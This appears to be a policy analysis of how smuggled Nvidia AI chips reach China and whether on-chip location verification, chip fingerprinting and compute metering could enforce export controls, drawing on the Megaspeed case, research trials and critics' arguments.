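Megaspeed is the best test of the existing checks, because both Nvidia and the US government examined the company while it was operating. Alice Huang founded it in 2023. IBTimes UK's *NVIDIA-Powered Servers Surface at Alice Huang-Linked China Site Ahead of Senate Export Hearing* reports that Nvidia approved Megaspeed as a customer within four days and that it became Nvidia's largest in South-East Asia. Bloomberg found that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 GPUs, while Nvidia's inventory of Megaspeed's sites found the equivalent of about 86,000. The gap of about 50,000 needs explaining, but the missing chips could have been in storage or at a site that Nvidia did not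 visit.

The official response was slow. US authorities opened an investigation in 2024, according to a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice departments reported in Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026). Commerce asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the following month. It was 23 November 2026 before Commerce added Megaspeed and six linked companies to the Entity List, its register of organisations that need a licence to receive American goods. The Treasury Secretary had by then complained publicly about the delay, according to *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). At a Senate hearing on 3 December, Senator Elizabeth Warren claimed that Commerce had reportedly "muzzled investigators" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate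 Banking Committee*).

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the same hearing that his company had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips to China, though Megaspeed had blocked some of Nvidia's inspections. He also said he had not told Nvidia's board about his relationship with Alice Huang, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and the Justice Department is still investigating. KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who said Nvidia had received subpoenas but was not a target.

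Restricted hardware has turned up at a Shanghai data centre linked to Alice Huang. According to The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*, Bloomberg found loan filings there in November 2026 that listed a GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 Blackwell chips. Bloomberg found no evidence that Megaspeed had diverted the rack. Reporters entered its serial number in a public warranty database and traced it to the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte, which declined to say who had bought it. An official register of buyers could have helped identify the purchaser without any new function on the chip.

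The discovery also undercut an argument Huang made to reporters in Taiwan in May 2025. He said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" and pointed out that the systems weighed nearly two tons (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says 'There's no evidence of any AI chip diversion'*, 2025). By the December hearing, he accepted that smugglers had taken computers with Nvidia chips into China, and blamed "our customers' customers' customer".

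### Why the checks miss so much

Sellers have little legal reason to look beyond their first customer. An exporter commits a crime only by breaking the rules wilfully, so a company that does the minimum is fairly safe, while one that investigates further may learn something it would have to act on. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls, can impose civil penalties on companies that did not know about a violation. Grunewald and Fist write that it is reportedly reluctant to do so.

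BIS also has few people of its own to look for violations. Grunewald and Fist counted six export control officers for all of East, South and South-East Asia, and reported that the bureau employed two Mandarin speakers in May 2024. The bureau's total budget was $191 million. Grunewald and Fist estimated that three smuggling cases alone had probably earned the smugglers more than twice what BIS spends on export enforcement in a year. Chinese law and an agreement between the two governments reportedly restrict what BIS officers can investigate inside China, where smuggled chips end up.

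Physical inspection has its own weaknesses. Six officers can hardly visit every large buyer in the region, and the Supermicro and Megaspeed cases suggest that buyers can get around a visit by showing inspectors dummy equipment or keeping them out. Some visits also have a different purpose. Epoch AI quotes an account of a $120 million order for a Chinese appliance maker, large enough to trigger a mandatory inspection by Nvidia staff, who wanted to make sure the equipment was properly installed.

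In 2025, US authorities also reportedly put location trackers in some shipments of advanced chips that they thought might be diverted to China. The evidence for this is thin, because the claim comes from Reuters through a news story that a forum user, erek, reposted in *Police bust chip counterfeiting outfit in China*. A tracker can expose a diversion in transit, and perhaps a whole smuggling network. But tracking only suspicious shipments misses diversions that nobody suspected, and a tracker stops being useful once someone finds it or separates it from the chips.

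People outside the control system discovered several of the leaks. Journalists learned of the Shanghai rack from loan documents. The Israeli security firm Lava spotted 32 B300s in the network of China Telecom, a state-owned company, because Nvidia's server-monitoring software was visible from outside the network. Lava could identify the chips but not their physical location.

A better-funded version of the same system might do much better. Grunewald and Fist recommend rewards for whistleblowers, a duty to notify BIS when controlled chips change hands, and a BIS budget of $313 million, the amount the White House requested for 2026. Lohn (2026) argued in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, testimony to a congressional commission, that more money for BIS would pay off if it stopped even a small fraction of illicit shipments. An on-chip mechanism should be compared with this improved system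 as well as the existing one.

### Whether the controls held Chinese developers back

Even a leaky control could succeed if it left its targets short of computing power. In two deals on Epoch AI's list, buyers in China paid $230 million for hardware that would have cost $180 million from the manufacturer, and $103 million for hardware that would have cost about $50 million. These markups suggest the hardware was hard to get. However, Grunewald and Fist found reports from 2024 that smuggled chips cost little more than legal ones in the United States and arrived within weeks, so the shortage may not have been severe for everyone.

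Developers also went to some trouble to use chips abroad. Chinese engineers carried hard drives of training data to rented servers in Malaysia, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Wccftech. Renting chips this way was generally legal until November 2026, because the export rules covered where a chip went and not who used it. A White House adviser said Moonshot AI, a leading Chinese developer, had used high-end Nvidia chips in Thailand. Chinese chips are improving, but training on them can take more time and engineering, according to The Korea Times' *How China gets the Nvidia chips it needs to develop AI* (2026).

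Lohn told the commission that Chinese models have tended to be about half a year behind the leading American ones. Jensen Huang argued in December 2025 that the restrictions had not slowed China down, though he was lobbying to sell there (*Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Visits Republicans as Debate over Intensifying AI Race*, The Japan News, 2025). By early 2025, the controls had not pushed Chinese developers onto Chinese chips. Using Epoch AI's data, Grunewald and Fist count only two of 22 notable models developed exclusively in China that had been trained on Chinese chips. Chinese developers still depended heavily on American designs and could still get them.

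Domestic supply has grown since. In 2025 China reportedly aimed to triple its AI chip production the next year, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. Huawei now expects its next AI chip in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule, and DeepSeek will reportedly train its next major model on Huawei hardware. Huang and other critics argue that the controls are driving this growth. If so, the controls could reduce China's computing power for a few years but increase it later.

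The controls' effect is hard to estimate from this evidence because nobody can observe how China would have done if it could buy chips freely. The half-year lag is a poor substitute for that comparison. American developers accuse Chinese ones of training on the outputs of American models, which would let a developer stay close behind with less computing power, so the lag could be small even if chips were scarce. Lohn thinks Chinese companies are mostly competing to spread cheap, free-to-use models rather than to build the most capable one at any cost, so a large lag wouldn't necessarily mean they lacked chips. A shortage might also affect something other than the lag, such as how many customers a company can serve.

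Both American and Chinese restrictions also kept changing. China bought almost $18 billion of H20s, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed to comply with the US rules, before Washington restricted them in April 2025. Washington allowed sales again in July, but Beijing then limited imports. Beijing seems to have done the same with the H200, a stronger chip that Washington later allowed Nvidia to sell. The US Commerce Secretary told the Senate in April 2026 that China had not bought any. Some of the shortage since mid-2025 is therefore due to Beijing's decision to limit imports to support its own chipmakers.

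The evidence suggests that the controls made computing more expensive and less convenient for Chinese developers, but it does not support an estimate of how many months they lost. The remote-access rules of 19 November 2026 may provide clearer evidence. According to Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*, they require a licence in countries including Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with exemptions for American companies. According to early reports, including The Standard's *How the Nvidia scandal exposes Chinese access to US chips*, the rules have largely cut off Chinese labs from newer chips. If that continues, models released in 2027 may show how much the loss of access matters, although Huawei's new chip will arrive at about the same time and could make the effect harder to isolate.

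### Which leaks a chip could close

Leakage on this scale is a good reason to want better checks, but it doesn't show that a check built into the chip would work. Such a check would have to stop the people accused of staging dummy servers for auditors, and they would presumably attack the chip as well.

If a mechanism had stopped all smuggling, China would have had about a third less AI compute at the end of 2025, based on Epoch AI's median estimate. Across the estimate's interval, the reduction ranges from about a fifth to more than half. These figures are a rough upper limit, because some of the buyers would have rented chips abroad or bought from Huawei instead. Delay-based location verification would not have caught the renters, because a chip that correctly reports being in Malaysia passes the check even if someone in China is using it remotely.

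Better information would not always have led to faster action. US authorities were already investigating Megaspeed in 2024 but did not blacklist it until November 2026. A location check might have revealed within weeks whether the company's 50,000 missing chips had gone to China, but if Warren's allegation is true, the delay had little to do with a lack of evidence.

Finally, the baseline estimate of smuggling is too imprecise to show whether a mechanism has helped. The top of Epoch AI's interval is more than five times the bottom, so smuggling could fall by half without visibly changing an estimate like this one. Grunewald and Fist recommend location verification partly because the chips' reports would provide data on how much smuggling there is. Anyone using those reports would still have to work out which of the chips that didn't report were in China and which were broken, switched off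 or in a warehouse.

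## Checking which chip is answering and where it is

Location verification is the function with the most evidence behind it. Since at least 2001, researchers have worked out where computers are by timing their replies over the internet, and they have recently tried the method on AI chips. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund calls location verification "proven technology". The timing is well understood, but it is much harder to be sure that the reply comes from the right chip, and the method can't locate a chip that never replies.

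### How a timed reply limits distance

In a delay-based check, the landmark server's challenge is a random number, which the chip signs with its device key and sends back. The round-trip time (RTT), from sending the challenge to receiving the signed reply, sets an upper limit on the distance *d* to the chip:

*d* ≤ *v*(RTT − *t*) / 2.

Here *v* is the speed of the signal and *t* is the time the chip needs to sign. Dividing by two accounts for the signal's round trip.

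The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, made the main early case for this method in 2024. Its *Location Verification for AI Chips* gives *v* as either the speed of light in optical fibre (about 200,000 km a second) or the speed of light in a vacuum (about 300,000 km a second). Each millisecond of round-trip time therefore allows for 100 km of distance at fibre speed, or 150 km at vacuum speed.

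Suppose a chip's owner says it is in Singapore, and a landmark there measures a round-trip time of 8 ms after deducting the signing time. The chip is within 800 km if the signal travelled at fibre speed, and within 1,200 km if it travelled at the speed of light. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km away, and a reply from there would take at least 17 ms even at the speed of light, so the chip is not in Shenzhen. It could still be in Malaysia or Indonesia, and the larger circle also includes Ho Chi Minh City. El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026) compares the idea to Apple's Find My, which shows people where their phones are. Timing from one landmark is much less precise, because it only places the chip somewhere inside a circle on the map.

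The owner can easily delay the chip's reply by holding it back or sending it by a longer route, but if only fast replies pass, the delay makes the chip fail. The owner can't make the reply travel faster than light, and can't prepare it in advance because the challenge is random. A machine closer to the landmark can't answer for the chip without its key. A proxy in Singapore, for example, would have to forward the challenge to the chip in Shenzhen and wait for the signed reply, which takes at least as long as challenging the chip directly.

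This protection applies to a rule that sets a maximum distance. A system that estimates the chip's actual position is easier to fool, because extra delay on some routes can shift the estimate. IAPS cites a 2010 experiment in which added delay moved a computer's apparent position by up to 1,000 km with a 74% chance of escaping detection. It therefore recommends that export-control checks test only whether the chip could be in a restricted country.

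If the regulator deducts 3 ms for signing and the owner finds a way to sign in 1 ms, the chip could be 200 km further away than the formula allows at fibre speed. Deducting nothing is safe, but it makes the circle slightly larger.

### Why honest chips can look far away

Internet traffic rarely travels in a straight line. In an example from IAPS, data sent from Moscow to New York, about 7,500 km apart, might travel 11,050 km via Stockholm and Munich. Congestion and routing agreements can affect travel time even more. The average round trip between Seoul and Shanghai took about 356 ms, slightly longer than between Seoul and Bratislava, even though Bratislava is roughly nine times as far from Seoul.

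IAPS used real network measurements to illustrate a location check. In its example, a chip in Tokyo answers a landmark in Osaka with a one-way time of 4.665 ms. At fibre speed, that puts the chip within 933 km of Osaka, so IAPS concludes that it is implausible for the chip to be in China. If the buyer resells the chip to a company in Shanghai, the one-way time rises to 24.24 ms and the limit to 4,848 km. The measurement no longer rules out China, so the regulator investigates.

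The Tokyo chip passes only because the calculation assumes the signal travels at fibre speed. At light speed, the same reply time means the chip could be up to about 1,400 km away, just far enough to include Shanghai, so an honest owner fails the check. After trying the light-speed limit on real measurements, IAPS thought that chips whose owners were honest about their location might fail more than half the time. A landmark in Tokyo would solve the problem in this example because the reply would take much less time.

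An unsigned design document that builds on IAPS's work and has the same title, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, proposes calibrating the system instead. The landmarks, whose positions are known, would regularly time messages to one another. The system would use these times to draw a curve relating delay to distance that covers about 95% of the landmark pairs. This would give tighter circles than either physical limit, and fewer chips with truthfully reported locations would fail the check.

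But a curve based on ordinary traffic can underestimate the distance if the owner uses a faster route. *CPV* (Abdou, Matrawy and van Oorschot, 2015) cites a rule of thumb that internet traffic travels at about four-ninths of the speed of light. By that rule, the 8 ms reply to Singapore would put the chip within about 530 km. An owner with a straight private fibre line could produce the same 8 ms from 800 km away. Network companies rent out spare fibre, known as dark fibre, and IAPS estimates that a line covering the roughly 100 km between Kaliningrad in Russia and Gdańsk in Poland would cost between $7,800 and $117,000 a month. One line could serve a whole data centre, so the cost per chip might be small.

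Setting *v* to the speed of light therefore makes the limit impossible to beat but fails many honest chips, while a calibrated *v* passes more of them but gives a well-equipped smuggler some room to cheat. Landmarks near the chips reduce this problem, because a short route allows less ordinary delay, but they don't solve it close to a border. Even a landmark next door to a chip in Gdańsk would need a reply in under 1 ms, at fibre speed, to show that the chip isn't in Kaliningrad.

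Much of the rest of the design deals with bad measurements. Each landmark would take about 20 readings and keep the shortest, since congestion can only lengthen a reply. The system would compare results over hours or days before flagging a chip. The landmarks also need protection. IAPS cites a study in which an attacker who controlled a third of the landmarks shifted the estimated location by about 700 km. The unsigned *Location Verification for AI Chips* proposes combining readings in a way that still works when a minority of landmarks are compromised.

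It also points out that most AI chips can't communicate with a landmark by themselves. The server's central processor has to pass the messages on, and the owner has to let them through its firewall. The system therefore needs some cooperation from the owner, even if it doesn't rely on anything the owner says.

None of this would be expensive. IAPS estimated in 2024 that several dozen landmarks would be enough to check for chips in restricted countries, and that the scheme would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) gives a higher estimate: under $1 million for the firmware, and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmark network. Even the top figure is less than a tenth of BIS's budget.

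### Satellites, cameras and inspectors

Satellite positioning is an alternative that can be accurate to about 3 metres, but the signals may not reach chips inside data centres, which are full of metal and radio interference. The signals are also easy to fake. IAPS cites researchers who built the necessary equipment for about $200, and others who used fake signals to steer a yacht off course without its instruments detecting it. A chip would report its location from whatever signal it received, and its owner, who controls the room, could supply a false one. The European Galileo system offers authenticated signals, which would make this harder, but the owner would have to install antennas.

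Internet addresses are even weaker evidence of a chip's location. The security firm Lava, which found the B300s on China Telecom's network, inferred their location from their addresses. According to The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs*, Lava warned that this evidence "is not definitive", since a proxy could route traffic through China while the hardware is elsewhere. A proxy could also make a chip in China appear to be abroad.

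Avellar and Grunewald compare six ways to check a chip's location, all of which they think the US could introduce within about a year. The table gives their ratings for effectiveness and access, and also includes satellite positioning, drawn from IAPS's account.

| Method | Effectiveness | Access to the site | How an owner could cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite positioning | Not rated | Needs a receiver and a clear signal | Broadcast a false signal |
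| Shipping documents | Low | Not invasive | Forge papers or hide behind other companies |
| Fixed cameras | Medium | Relatively invasive, for setup only | Feed in synthetic video |
| Video walkthrough directed by an auditor | Medium | Relatively invasive | Stage the scene or alter the video |
| On-site inspection | High | Invasive | Set out dummy servers with false labels |
| Random return requests | High | Relatively invasive | Send a replica or swap serial numbers |
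| Delay-based verification | High | Not invasive | Use faster private lines or take over landmarks |

On-site inspection is the only method rated High that inspectors already use for export controls. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors allege that the dummy servers carried manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, and that one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the visit. Avellar and Grunewald recommend checking that the equipment runs. The best evidence would come from having a powered-on chip attest to its identity, so even a physical inspection may rely on the device key.

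Auditors can check chips over live video instead of travelling to the site. They can ask staff to open a particular rack or hold up a code, which makes it harder to play a recording. This is less reassuring now that video can be generated in real time, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest adding laser scanners, which nuclear inspectors use to detect movement around stored material. The owner would then have to fake the video and the scans at the same time.

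Under random return requests, the government would pick chips by serial number and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send them to a nearby US embassy or trade office. As with random inspections for tampering, about 300 requests would probably expose a company that had lost 1% of its chips. The requests would add little to ordinary maintenance, which already involves replacing chips. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 AI chips in which about 0.45% needed replacing each year.

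A smuggler could still bring back one chip before the deadline, since a direct flight from Shenzhen to Singapore takes about four hours. Avellar and Grunewald would reduce this risk by requiring the use of an established shipping company. Bringing back several hundred chips at short notice would be much harder.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University (CSET) reached a similar conclusion in 2026. It found that delay-based checks and physical inspections are the two best methods, and that delay-based checks are more cost-effective. It recommends combining delay-based checks with a small number of inspections. This makes sense because each method can catch problems that the other misses. Delay-based checks can expose dummy servers that might fool an inspector, because dummy servers can't sign a challenge, and inspectors can visit sites where the chips are offline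 and can't respond.

Avellar and Grunewald class delay-based verification as novel, meaning that nobody uses it for export controls yet. A "High" rating for the method is therefore a forecast made without any experience with smugglers.

### What the tests have measured

The most relevant demonstration is also the one with the fewest details. Avellar and Grunewald write that someone has successfully built a "rudimentary" version for Nvidia's H100. They don't name the builder or explain "rudimentary", and they don't report how many chips it covered, how accurate the distances were or how often it failed, so regulators have no error rate to use. The test counts as a laboratory prototype rather than a working national system, because they list the firmware update and the landmark network among the steps still to take.

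Nvidia has since confirmed that it is developing location checks based on communication delays between a chip and Nvidia's own servers. The checks will reportedly appear first on Blackwell chips. Some Nvidia customers now have to use the company's Fleet Intelligence tool.

In *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (June 2026), Alpay and Alpay took the position of a customer who rents a GPU and wants to check the provider's claims about it. They had no special access to the machine and did not use Nvidia's keys. To find the GPU's location, they used RIPE Atlas, a public network of small measuring devices whose positions are on record.

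For a V100, an older Nvidia data-centre chip, 167 of these devices served as landmarks and placed the chip within 270 km of its declared site. For a B200, from the Blackwell generation, 169 devices responded. One reported an impossibly fast reply from a distant place, probably because its recorded position was wrong, and Alpay and Alpay discarded it. The other 168 placed the B200 within 44 km of the claimed data centre. The results differ mainly because of how close the nearest landmark was, which limited the distance to 79 km for the B200 and 298 km for the V100.

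Alpay and Alpay then tested whether the same measurements would fit 11 decoy locations for each chip, and rejected all 11 both times. An earlier run with only 30 landmarks did worse. Its tightest circle had a radius of 3,168 km, and they could not rule out Reykjavik when the chip was in Sofia. They report nine rejections out of 11 for that run, but their list of 11 includes the true site, so only ten were false.

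All 11 decoys were rejected, but 11 is a small sample. By the formula for perfect trials, the miss rate could still be as high as 1 − 0.05<sup>1/11</sup>, or about 24%. Even that figure is optimistic, because the decoys were only points on a map, and no host moved a chip, rented a private line or lied about its location. The 11 rejections also came from one set of measurements on one machine, so they aren't independent trials. They show that good measurements of a cooperative host can rule out distant cities, which physics nearly guarantees.

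The study's timing method has another weakness. For the B200, the landmarks timed an ordinary response from an open network port on the host, which didn't involve the GPU. A proxy in the right city could send that response while the GPU was somewhere else. The delay formula would then correctly limit where the proxy could be, but not where the GPU could be.

An experiment from 2013 was more demanding in one respect. Abdou, Matrawy and van Oorschot designed Client Presence Verification (CPV) for websites that need to know where a visitor is, such as gambling and video services. Three servers form a triangle around the place where the visitor claims to be, and they measure the delays among themselves and to the visitor. Lines from the visitor to the corners form three smaller triangles, whose areas add up to the area of the large one if the visitor is inside it and to more if the visitor is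 outside. Extra delay tends to increase this difference, so it doesn't help someone outside appear to be inside.

The test of CPV covered 80 computers in the United States and Canada, with 146 true location claims and 2,301 false ones. The false claims came from computers that were actually somewhere else, unlike the decoys in the 2026 study. CPV correctly rejected 1,749 of the 1,803 claims that were more than 200 km from the truth, or 97%. Its precision was coarse, since the areas it checked were as large as a circle with a radius of about 400 km.

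The errors were concentrated near the edges of the triangles. With every computer included, CPV wrongly rejected 13% of the true claims and accepted 7.3% of the false ones. Leaving out honest computers close to an edge reduced these rates to 2% and 1%. But Abdou and colleagues chose the best thresholds for each triangle using the same data, so a new set of computers would probably have produced more errors. The false claimants also did not try to manipulate the delays, a possibility that Abdou and colleagues addressed with a geometric argument.

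Later studies of ordinary computers have improved the precision. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, which names no author, cites results within 100 km in Europe using 80 landmarks, and similar precision in the US using 450. That is more than enough to support an export rule for most countries. Nobody has published a trial with AI chips in ordinary data centres in which a hostile team can move some of the chips and build any network it likes.

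### Making sure it is the right chip

Someone with physical access to a chip and the right equipment can extract its key. A smuggler could then move the chip to Shenzhen and leave a decoy in Singapore that signs with the extracted key. The landmark would still measure 8 ms every week, so the record would not show that the chip had moved.

Landmark servers can be faked too. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, Scott Best of the chip-security company Rambus describes an owner who sets up fake ones inside a private data centre. A chip that calculates its own location could then place itself 5 ms from a trusted server when it is really communicating with a fake one in the next room. The landmarks therefore also have to prove their identity to the chip.

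One way to depend less on keys is to identify a chip by its physical characteristics. No two chips are made exactly alike, and the small differences affect how long certain operations take. Alpay and Alpay measured how quickly each part of a GPU could reach its memory. The resulting map for an RTX 5090, a consumer card, hardly changed during six hours at full load and differed clearly from the map for an RTX PRO 6000, a workstation card. But the two products have different numbers of processing units, so telling them apart was a fairly easy test. Alpay and Alpay rely on earlier research for the claim that the method can distinguish two chips of the same model.

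Another problem with a fixed map is that an owner who has a copy can resend it from anywhere. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) avoids this problem by making the fingerprint depend on a random number, or seed, that the server chooses for each check.

In this method, one thread on each of the GPU's processing units races to read a shared counter and add one to it. Data-centre GPUs have more than a hundred of these units. The order in which the threads reach the counter reflects tiny differences in the hardware. A seed determines which threads take part and how long each waits, so a new seed produces a new fingerprint. The manufacturer would record fingerprints for many seeds before selling the chip. Later, a server would send the chip one of those seeds, compare the returned fingerprint with the recorded one and time the reply.

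Tee and Happel tested whether they could identify a chip by its fingerprint, using 24 rented H200s. They ran each chip ten times with each of two seeds, for a total of 480 runs. They used eight runs from each set of ten as the record and tried to match the other two to it. A single run identified the right chip 98.8% of the time (95% confidence interval 97.3% to 99.5%). Taking the better match from two runs raised this to 100% (interval 98.5% to 100%). In a separate check on eight GPUs, 16 seeds gave clearly different fingerprints.

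These are good results for a first attempt, but 24 chips are very few. They form 276 pairs, while 1,000 chips form 499,500, and a smuggler with a large stock could look for the two most alike. The confidence intervals describe repeated runs on the tested chips, so they reveal little about how often such similar chips occur. Tee and Happel also haven't shown that a fingerprint survives years of use, shipping, a restart or a change in temperature. If a fingerprint drifted as the chip aged, honest owners would fail the check.

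Recording the fingerprints would also take time. Each run lasts about 2.9 seconds. A weekly check for five years would need 260 seeds, because each seed should be used only once. With eight runs per seed, the manufacturer would spend about an hour and 40 minutes on every chip before selling it.

The running time is a more serious problem for location. The server can't separate the time the chip spends on the fingerprint from the time the signal spends travelling. If an owner made the calculation 1% faster, for example by running the chip above its normal speed, that would save 29 ms. At fibre speed, the chip could then be another 2,900 km away, which is more than the distance from Singapore to Shenzhen. Tee and Happel recognise the general problem and say that the fingerprint is secure only if nobody can speed it up or simulate it. They haven't yet tested either condition against an attacker.

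The server could avoid the problem by timing a quick signed reply and asking for the fingerprint separately. But then a decoy in Singapore with a copied key could answer the timed challenge while the real chip in Shenzhen supplied the fingerprint. The study by Alpay and Alpay has the same gap, because it measured the network delay and the memory map separately. Closing the gap would require a fingerprint that takes a few milliseconds at most, or one whose running time nobody can shorten.

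Another way to tie a chip to its surroundings may be to have neighbouring machines keep checking that the others are still there, a system Mark Tehranipoor of the University of Florida described to Semiconductor Engineering. It doesn't reveal where the machines are, but a smuggler would have to move the whole group together. This could expose the theft of a few servers from a large data centre, but it would be less effective against a company that diverts an entire shipment before switching it on.

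### Chips that never reply

Delay-based verification works only when a chip has power and a network connection. Avellar and Grunewald point out that it can't detect a diversion during shipping or warehouse storage. This gap is important because smugglers often redirect servers before anyone installs them. The first sign would be that the chips never reported from their intended destination.

Some legitimate data centres are also permanently offline for security reasons. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says that the Chip Security Act would allow periodic on-site audits for them. This exception is reasonable, but it would bring back the inspections that the automatic check was supposed to reduce, and it would give smugglers a reason to claim that their data centres are offline.

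A chip's failure to respond is weak evidence that it has been smuggled, because chips also break. At a replacement rate of 0.45% a year, a fleet of a million chips would lose 4,500 a year to ordinary faults. If smugglers took another 100, those would be hard to spot among the broken ones. The unsigned *Location Verification for AI Chips* proposes requiring owners to report when they resell a chip or take it out of service. The regulator would also need a way to confirm these reports, such as collecting a sample of the broken chips.

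A register of owners would help a great deal, because a regulator with only a list of serial numbers doesn't know whom to contact when chips stop replying. With a register, it could see that 500 chips belonging to the same company stopped replying in the same week, and ask that company where they are.

Even a perfect location check would not show who is using the chip. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes renting advanced chips through the cloud as a path of least resistance for organisations that can't buy them directly.

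In November 2026, researchers at UnemploymentLabs found statistical traces of Blackwell chips in several Chinese models, including DeepSeek V4. They compared patterns in the models' numbers with those that different chips produce at the start of training. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained* reports that the method identifies the family of chip but can't establish where the chips were or whether anyone broke the export rules. To establish either, an investigator would have to connect this evidence to records of particular chips and customers.

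### Can the check deter people who could evade it?

Critics have argued since the Chip Security Act appeared in 2025 that smugglers would get round it. Hoefer (2025), in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, says that owners could send pings through proxies or disable them fairly easily. He adds that knowing where a chip is helps little unless the government also knows who is using it, and that honest companies would carry most of the burden.

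The point about proxies is mostly wrong for a well-designed check, because a proxy adds delay and a slow reply fails. A proxy is a threat only if it has the chip's key or if the system never ties the timing to the chip. Hoefer is right about remote users and that an owner can disable the check by disconnecting the chip. His objection about the burden depends on how many chips with honest owners fail the check, which nobody has measured in normal use.

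Supporters don't claim the check is impossible to evade. According to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025), an owner who delays the replies would produce a suspiciously large area of possible locations, perhaps the whole globe, which would itself warn the regulator. The warning would be weak where ordinary connections are slow. IAPS admits that it would be very difficult to tell whether a poor reading comes from deliberate delay or from the network.

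IAPS argues more broadly that "something is better than nothing". It compares location checks to a spam filter, which stops most junk mail even though a skilled sender can get past it. A company that fears for its reputation would probably not try to cheat. A more determined one would have to keep a false location consistent for every chip and every check, and a single mistake could expose it. IAPS expects higher costs even for owners who don't mind getting caught, because they would have to build and maintain the means of deception.

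The argument about owners who don't mind getting caught is the weakest of these. A buyer in China with a rack of smuggled chips can keep it disconnected from the landmarks and use it without faking anything, unless the chips also need permission to run. The check puts pressure on the company that was supposed to have the chips. A cloud provider in Singapore that wants to order more chips next year has a lot to lose if its last order stops reporting, but a shell company set up for a single purchase has very little to lose and may no longer exist by the time its chips fail to report.

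Deterrence therefore depends on what the seller does with the information. If Nvidia needed location reports showing that a buyer's earlier chips were in the right country before it shipped more, a smuggler could still divert the first batch but would find it hard to do it again. This rule would hinder large schemes that run for years more than small ones. It would be useful even if the regulator never recovered a chip, since an operation on the scale alleged in the Supermicro case needs many shipments.

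People disagree about how much location checks would expose honest owners. Hoefer worries that tracking would create a security risk and a global record of sensitive sites. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank that supports the idea, told AI Frontiers that the exchange reveals nothing about what a customer is doing with the chip and doesn't show exactly where the chip is. This is true when a single landmark is used only to rule out China. A dense network of landmarks would reveal more, as the 44 km result for the B200 suggests, so a regulator that wants fewer false alarms near a border would have to collect more precise location data.

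The check can also save inspectors a lot of work without catching anyone directly. If 99% of the honest chips in a country pass each week, inspectors can concentrate on the companies whose chips don't. If only half pass, as IAPS feared might happen with the strictest limit, the results hardly narrow the search. Volunteers could measure the share of honest chips that pass in a field trial without any hostile testing, because that share depends mainly on ordinary networks and the distance to the landmarks.

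## Checking what a chip is computing

Knowing where a chip is doesn't show whether it is answering customers' questions or training a model that an agreement forbids. Many of the rules that governments have written or proposed depend on this difference, because they apply to training runs above a certain size or require safety tests before a company deploys a model widely. Baker and colleagues point out that inspectors would have much the same task under any of these rules. They would have to find out which models, data and code the chips used, so that someone could test them. They would also have to rule out undeclared work, because even a careful test of the declared model wouldn't detect a second model running on other chips.

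### Counting operations

A meter on each chip would be the obvious source of evidence for a rule like the EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The H100 already has performance counters that, according to Ansari, track arithmetic operations, instructions, memory accesses, power use and data sent to other chips and the server. Adapting these counters would be the cheapest way to get a meter, but Ansari considers it the weakest design against a hostile owner, because anyone can reach the counters through firmware interfaces and Nvidia designed them for debugging, not to withstand tampering.

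Even a counter that hasn't been tampered with doesn't distinguish training from other work. Suppose each chip averages 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second. A cluster of 10,000 chips would reach 10<sup>25</sup> operations in about 29 days, whether it was training one model or answering questions. The total also doesn't show how many models the operations went into, or whether the same training run continued in another data centre. A count could show that a small operator hadn't reached the threshold, but the regulator could work that out from the number of chips, since 1,000 of them would need more than nine months to reach it.

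More detailed readings can help identify what a chip is computing, but collecting them can slow the work down. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes WAVE, a 2026 system that used 24 performance counters to distinguish types of inference (running a finished model) with 87% to 93% accuracy. The profiling software that read the counters added between 1,200% and 5,300% to the running time, so a one-hour job would take between 13 and 54 hours, which is too slow for any data centre to use continuously.

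A purpose-built meter could avoid this slowdown, but no working prototype exists, so nobody can test its security by trying to attack it. CNAS expected it would take four years after chipmakers finished development for enough of the new chips to reach data centres.

### Recognising training from its side effects

Training leaves traces that an observer can measure without seeing the model or the data. According to Ansari's survey, the often-quoted 95% accuracy when users cooperate comes from classifiers that learned from datasets such as the MIT Supercloud Dataset, which records jobs on a university computing cluster. The classifiers recognised AI training across ten kinds of model from power use, network traffic, processor utilisation and memory traffic. Since that survey, several researchers have tested similar classifiers on disguised training.

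Rahman and Tajdari used readings that Nvidia's standard monitoring software, NVML, already provides. They sampled nine quantities once a second, including power, temperature, memory use and clock speed. They made 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop card to the B200. Their classifier distinguished training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy across all the runs, some of which were disguised training.

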